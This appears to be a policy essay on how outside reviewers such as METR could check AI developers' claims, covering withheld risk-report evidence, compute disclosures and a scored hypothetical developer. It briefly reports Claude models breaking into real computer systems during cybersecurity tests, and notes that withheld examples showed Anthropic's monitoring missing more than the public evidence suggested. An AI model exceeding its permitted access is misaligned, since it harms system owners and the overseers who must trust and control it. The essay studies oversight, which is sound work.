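On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They did not name any affected algorithm. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

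The companies argued that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses. A published attack would also help criminals until people had replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic had published its work when the danger was smaller. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so outside cryptographers could examine the work without putting anyone at risk.

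The companies have also acted, at significant expense, as if they believe their own warning. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) is more critical and warns that two companies and a few officials are becoming the private owners of knowledge about where the internet's cryptography fails. It also compares two government notices of December 2. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could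 be true, since a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. But a hospital or bank would struggle to tell from the notices how quickly it needs to replace its systems.

Outsiders can't check the word "promptly" either, because the companies withheld the dates. A cleared reviewer could confirm how many days passed between each discovery and the report to the government without publishing the dates. A reviewer who is a cryptographer could also test the discovery by choosing a message and asking the companies to forge a signature on it. A successful forgery would prove that the attack is practical without exposing the method, but it would show her which system was broken, so she would have to keep that secret. The test would not work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but would still take centuries.

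The NSA has the expertise to do all this and may have done it. But it also breaks foreign codes, which gives it a reason to keep some weaknesses secret, so a second reviewer from outside the intelligence agencies would be useful.

Claims of dangerous capability can also be good for business. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported this while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. To investors, a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence that the model is very capable. OpenAI may have been entirely sincere, but independent testing would be a better basis for trusting its claims.

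### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is the closest existing equivalent of a cleared reviewer for AI. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts with METR for its first review of the company, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report and got answers to about two dozen questions.

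In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

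The October review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the company's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

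The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But even a careful reader of the public version would have come away too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers corrected that by stating which way the withheld evidence pointed without revealing the examples, and any reviewer of secret evidence could do the same.

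This check was limited because Jurkovic and her colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and could not look for anything it left out. The surveillance court in the Carter Page case similarly worked only from the FBI's applications. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

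METR got much wider access for its next project, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, with the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, and conducted about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

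The team could also compare Anthropic's public and private wording, as described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In August the company publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. By the four verdicts applied earlier to the claims about Iraq, the public sentence was overstated, because it was more certain than the private version and left out an important doubt.

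The doubt mattered because Anthropic has thresholds for automated research at which it is supposed to become more careful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that the missing details had commercial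 value and might help other labs speed up. The concern about other labs gives Anthropic a stronger argument for secrecy than an ordinary company would have, because someone who thinks AI is already advancing dangerously fast should not want Anthropic to publish ways of speeding it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which ones were needed for which purpose.

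Even preparing for a reviewer can expose mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR.

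### The training compute that outsiders got wrong

A developer can sometimes correct a public mistake by disclosing a single number. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations each. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

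Vladimir Nesov was one of the people who had guessed too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a LessWrong forum discussion started by *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov halved an estimate of the hardware behind the models, from the equivalent of 50,000 chips to 25,000, and pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that the strongest models used more.

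The error matters because governments use compute to decide which models to regulate. The transparency laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶ operations, so legislators who relied on public estimates may have thought the laws covered models they don't cover. backslashN worried about proposed international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might not need a large cluster.

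Kaplan published the information in response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released his company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki suggested that labs could agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they were better at monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss doesn't capture anything a model learns in the second stage. For example, three of Anthropic's older Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. He would combine tests of finished models with other measures, and have independent evaluators check them inside the labs.

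Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the two companies measured loss on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Anthropic also chose when to disclose the compute figure, which supported Kaplan's case against relying on a single measure. The disclosure could be selective even if Kaplan is right. An evaluator with access to the training records could settle whether it was by confirming the figure and listing the models with higher ones.

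### Which procedures carry over

The table sets out what made each government procedure effective when it worked, and how close developers come to facing the same thing.

| Government procedure | What made it work | What developers face now | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated record of the reason, such as a finding | A named person signs before acting, and someone outside gets a copy | State laws require published risk frameworks and assessments, but no signed reason for a release | Easily: it is cheap and can stay confidential |
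| Testing the evidence | Experts see the contrary evidence and talk to dissenters | METR's reviews, where the developer agrees to them | Well for capability and safety, badly for competitors, because the reviewer cannot open a rival's files |
| Comparing public and secret versions | The auditor has both texts and can publish a verdict | METR compared some of Anthropic's wording; state laws make developers keep the full text but name nobody to read it | Well, if a law names a reader |
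| Briefing legislators | Committees have staff, subpoenas and control of the budget | No routine briefings | Partly: a committee can subpoena a company but cannot cut its budget |
| Independent reviewers | A legal right to the files and some protection from dismissal | Access by contract in the United States; the EU's AI Office can demand information | Only with a statute |
| Courts | A judge can order documents and punish a refusal | The same, usually under a protective order | It already applies, but few people have grounds to sue over a release |
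| Special advocates | A lawyer who has read the secret file argues against the government | Nothing similar | Possibly: someone with access could argue the case for delay before a release |
| Later disclosure | A date set in advance, or an inquiry with the papers | No date; a trade secret can last forever | Easily, and sooner than for governments, because AI secrets go stale in months or a few years |
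| Penalties | Officials can lose office or face prosecution, though they often escape both | Modest fines, lost customers and lawsuits from investors | Badly, without new law |

### "A rival will match us within three months"

Developers often defend their speed by pointing to competitors. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a company at the frontier has far more power to raise the whole industry's standards. So8res, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), is unconvinced, and thinks that people who build something this dangerous because they can do it more safely than their competitors take on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force them to race. Both positions depend partly on how close the competitors are, and a developer can get that wrong, as American officials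 did with the missile gap.

Suppose that a developer called Larch releases a model on March 1, 2027, two months before its safety team wanted to. It tells the public that a rival, Osprey, will match the model within three months. Both companies are invented. Before the release, Larch's chief executive signs this record and gives a copy to an outside reviewer:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release on March 1 instead of May 1 |
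| Time | Decided and written down on February 24 |
| Claim | By June 1, Osprey will be selling a model that scores at least as high as ours on three named tests |
| Probability | 80% |
| Evidence | A customer saw Osprey demonstrate such a model; an investor heard that it would launch in May |
| Contrary evidence and dissent | Our own forecasting team says 45%; the head of safety objects |
| What would have changed the decision | A probability below 50% |

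Larch publishes only the claim, the date and the probability. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full record, a short code that anyone can later recompute from the record to confirm that the text has not changed. The reviewer still needs a copy of the record, because a company could write several contradictory records and later reveal only the one whose prediction came true.

The reviewer reads the notes behind the record and interviews the people who wrote them. She finds that the customer and the investor both heard about the model from the same Osprey salesperson, who had a strong incentive to exaggerate. The two reports therefore count as only one piece of evidence, the same problem that made President Bush's daily briefs on Iraq misleading. She publishes three sentences: Larch wrote its reason down before the release, the evidence comes mainly from one source, and the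 company's own forecasters thought the claim much less likely. She names nobody and reveals no trade secret, but her readers now know that 80% was probably too high.

Osprey has nothing comparable on sale on June 1 and launches its model on June 20, so Larch's claim was false. That alone proves little, because predictions correctly given an 80% chance still fail one time in five.

A May launch by Osprey would also have needed careful interpretation. Osprey might have hurried because Larch had just released its model, which would have made the prediction partly self-fulfilling. A reviewer could check by finding out which launch date Osprey had planned in February, but she would need access to both companies.

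Even a correct forecast would not have fully justified the early release. If Osprey had matched the model on June 1, Larch could have given its safety team the extra two months and still been first. A reader can raise this objection because the record states what Larch gave up as well as what it feared.

### Scoring ten claims

Over several years, a reviewer could collect enough of these predictions to judge the developer's record. Suppose Larch makes ten such claims, each at 80%, and five come true. Larch's Brier score, the measure that researchers applied to the Canadian analysts' forecasts, comes out like this:

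- Each of the five true claims adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, for a total of 0.20.
- Each of the five false claims adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for a total of 3.20.
- The sum is 3.40, and dividing it by ten gives 0.34.

Lower scores are better. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened. Larch did worse than that, so people would have been better off ignoring its stated confidence. If eight of the ten claims had come true, as 80% confidence implies, Larch would have scored 0.16.

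When a forecaster always gives the same probability, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *p* is the share of claims that came true. For Larch, the first part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which reflects how unpredictable the events were. The second part is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, which is the penalty for overconfidence.

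Bad luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. If each claim had an 80% chance of being right and the claims were independent, Larch would have got five or fewer right only about 3% of the time. But claims about the same rival in the same year are not independent, since one cancelled project could make several fail together. Ten claims are enough to justify asking questions, but they hardly prove that a company has been exaggerating on purpose.

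A company could protect its score by making easy predictions, or by describing its rivals so vaguely that nobody can tell whether it was right. The reviewer should therefore require each prediction to include a date, a named test and a threshold, and should score every claim about competitors that the company used to defend a decision.

### Who chooses the reviewer

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". The main point is that Anthropic could end METR's access in roughly the way it would cancel a contract. The CIA could not have ended the Senate's study of its detention program that way. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too many ties to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also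 hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Payment is a smaller problem in this case. METR took no money from Anthropic for assessing the company's research speed, only free use of its models, mostly to analyze data. METR's reviews are also hard to see as favors, since they called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October. But each time METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low. Independence would matter most if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use, and nobody has yet seen what would happen then.

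Experimental evidence suggests that changing who picks and pays auditors can make audits more honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly chosen auditor paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because a smokestack reading is much easier to recheck than a judgment about a model's motives. But a levy on developers could pay for a similar fund, and a public body could assign the reviewers.

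### Antitrust law

A reviewer who could see several developers' plans would be in the best position to test their claims about competitors. Developers can't simply share these plans with one another, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and courts may treat the exchange of launch dates as evidence of such an agreement. This rule protects customers, since companies that know each other's plans can all slow down or keep prices high.

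Until 2023, the American antitrust agencies had guidelines, written for health care, on when competitors could safely share information on prices and costs. A third party had to collect the information, the data had to be more than three months old, and the published figures had to combine data from at least five companies. AI developers' claims about their competitors would not meet most of these conditions, because the claims concern the next three months and few companies develop frontier AI.

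A government reviewer could avoid much of the difficulty. Each developer would give the reviewer its own plans in confidence, and the reviewer would tell the public only whether a particular claim was reasonable. But if Larch learns that its claim about Osprey was reasonable, it learns roughly when Osprey will launch. The reviewer could prevent this by publishing the verdict only after the rival's launch, but the public would then get its answer late.

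Developers can test each other's released products more freely. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies ran safety evaluations on each other's public models in the summer of 2025. That precedent is useful for safety claims but helps little with claims about unreleased models.

### No voters and small fines

A president who misleads the country can lose the next election, but people who never bought a developer's product have no vote on who runs the company, even if its model endangers them. Customers can leave, but they mostly choose a model for its price and abilities, and few would switch because the developer had exaggerated a rival's progress.

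Once these companies sell shares to the public, securities law may impose the heaviest penalty for a false claim about a model's abilities. A company that knowingly misleads investors about something important to its value risks lawsuits and, in serious cases, prosecution. But securities law protects people who lose money on the shares, and an exaggeration that frightens a government into allowing a faster release might well raise the share price.

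The fines in the state transparency laws are small for companies of this size. Legislators also need to be able to rely on what developers tell them. Mowshowitz discusses criticism of Anthropic over a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems. The company blamed a mistake in how the tests were set up, not "misaligned goals" in the models, but later backed away from that explanation. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. A committee with access to the transcripts could have tested the explanation when the letter arrived.

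### Audits, internal reports and whistleblowers

California's legislature has twice considered compulsory audits. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required one every year. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, but the final version only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The EU's code of practice asks companies to have independent outside evaluators assess the most capable models, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

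Amodei has proposed something closer to bank supervision, in which regulators work inside the bank alongside its staff. In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, he called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so alone if necessary. Gyges objects that a bank, unlike a developer that grants access voluntarily, cannot send its supervisors away. The proposal would meet that objection if the law required developers to grant access and the government chose the evaluators.

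Audits of finished products may also come too late, because developers use new models internally before they announce them. METR found it useful to learn the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. A public report could give that date, the kinds of work the model does and any serious incidents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measurements: how much of the company's AI research is performed by AI, how well people oversee the actions of its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic published a first set of its own figures and plans to have evaluators from several organizations monitor them. The figures will be most useful if other developers adopt the same definitions, since a company can change its result substantially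 by choosing its own definition of "performed by AI."

Employees can report what a reviewer misses. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to update the person who made the report each month on the investigation. The act would probably protect a safety researcher who knew that her company's published account of catastrophic risk was false and reported it.

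Larch's forecaster probably would not be protected. He works on competitors, not on safety incidents, and an exaggerated claim about Osprey is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The act also does not protect outside reviewers or other contractors. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and protect reports to Congress, but only reports about lawbreaking, security weaknesses or a substantial danger. American intelligence analysts have a similar problem, since their procedure for reporting an urgent concern does not cover a false public justification. A legislature could fix this for AI by protecting anyone who reports that a developer has materially misstated its own internal assessment to the public or a government.

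### Earning trust by giving up control

Developers who deserve trust have their own reason to want reviewers they can't dismiss. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made this argument about presidents in *The Credible Executive* (2007). They worry that the public, unable to tell a good president from a bad one, will deny the good one powers it would want him to have if it knew he was good. Most writers on executive power worry instead that the public will trust a bad president. *The Credible Executive* proposes that a good president bind himself in ways a bad one would be unwilling to accept, for example by appointing people from the other party, handing a question to an independent commission, or making his decision process more open.

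Suppose an honest developer exaggerates one of its 20 public claims by mistake, and a dishonest developer exaggerates ten of its 20 on purpose. A reviewer would expose every exaggeration, and each exposure would cost the developer $50 million in lost business. Accepting a reviewer would then cost the honest developer $50 million and the dishonest one $500 million. If the trust gained by having a reviewer is worth $200 million, only the honest developer will accept one, so the public can infer that a developer with a reviewer is honest. The public can't infer this if developers can cancel the review just before publication, because the dishonest developer can then accept a reviewer too.

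Amodei's reply to his critics is partly an argument of this kind. He listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, its strong safeguards against biological weapons, and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, though he thinks other considerations had forced the company to act in several cases. The critics cite, among other things, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

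The sacrifices Anthropic has made are evidence of what its leaders want, but they do not bind the company. The rewritten policy shows that a promise binds a developer very little if the developer can change it. A developer that keeps this freedom cannot expect the trust it would earn by giving it up. Amodei may still be right that the old commitment had become unwise, and Posner and Vermeule would accept that binding yourself sometimes prevents you from making the better choice.

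METR's agreement for the November assessment bound Anthropic in a small way that worked. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted heavily, and METR's disclosures showed readers how much of the evidence they were not seeing. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement by giving evaluators a fixed term and agreeing to publish the reason if it ended their access early.
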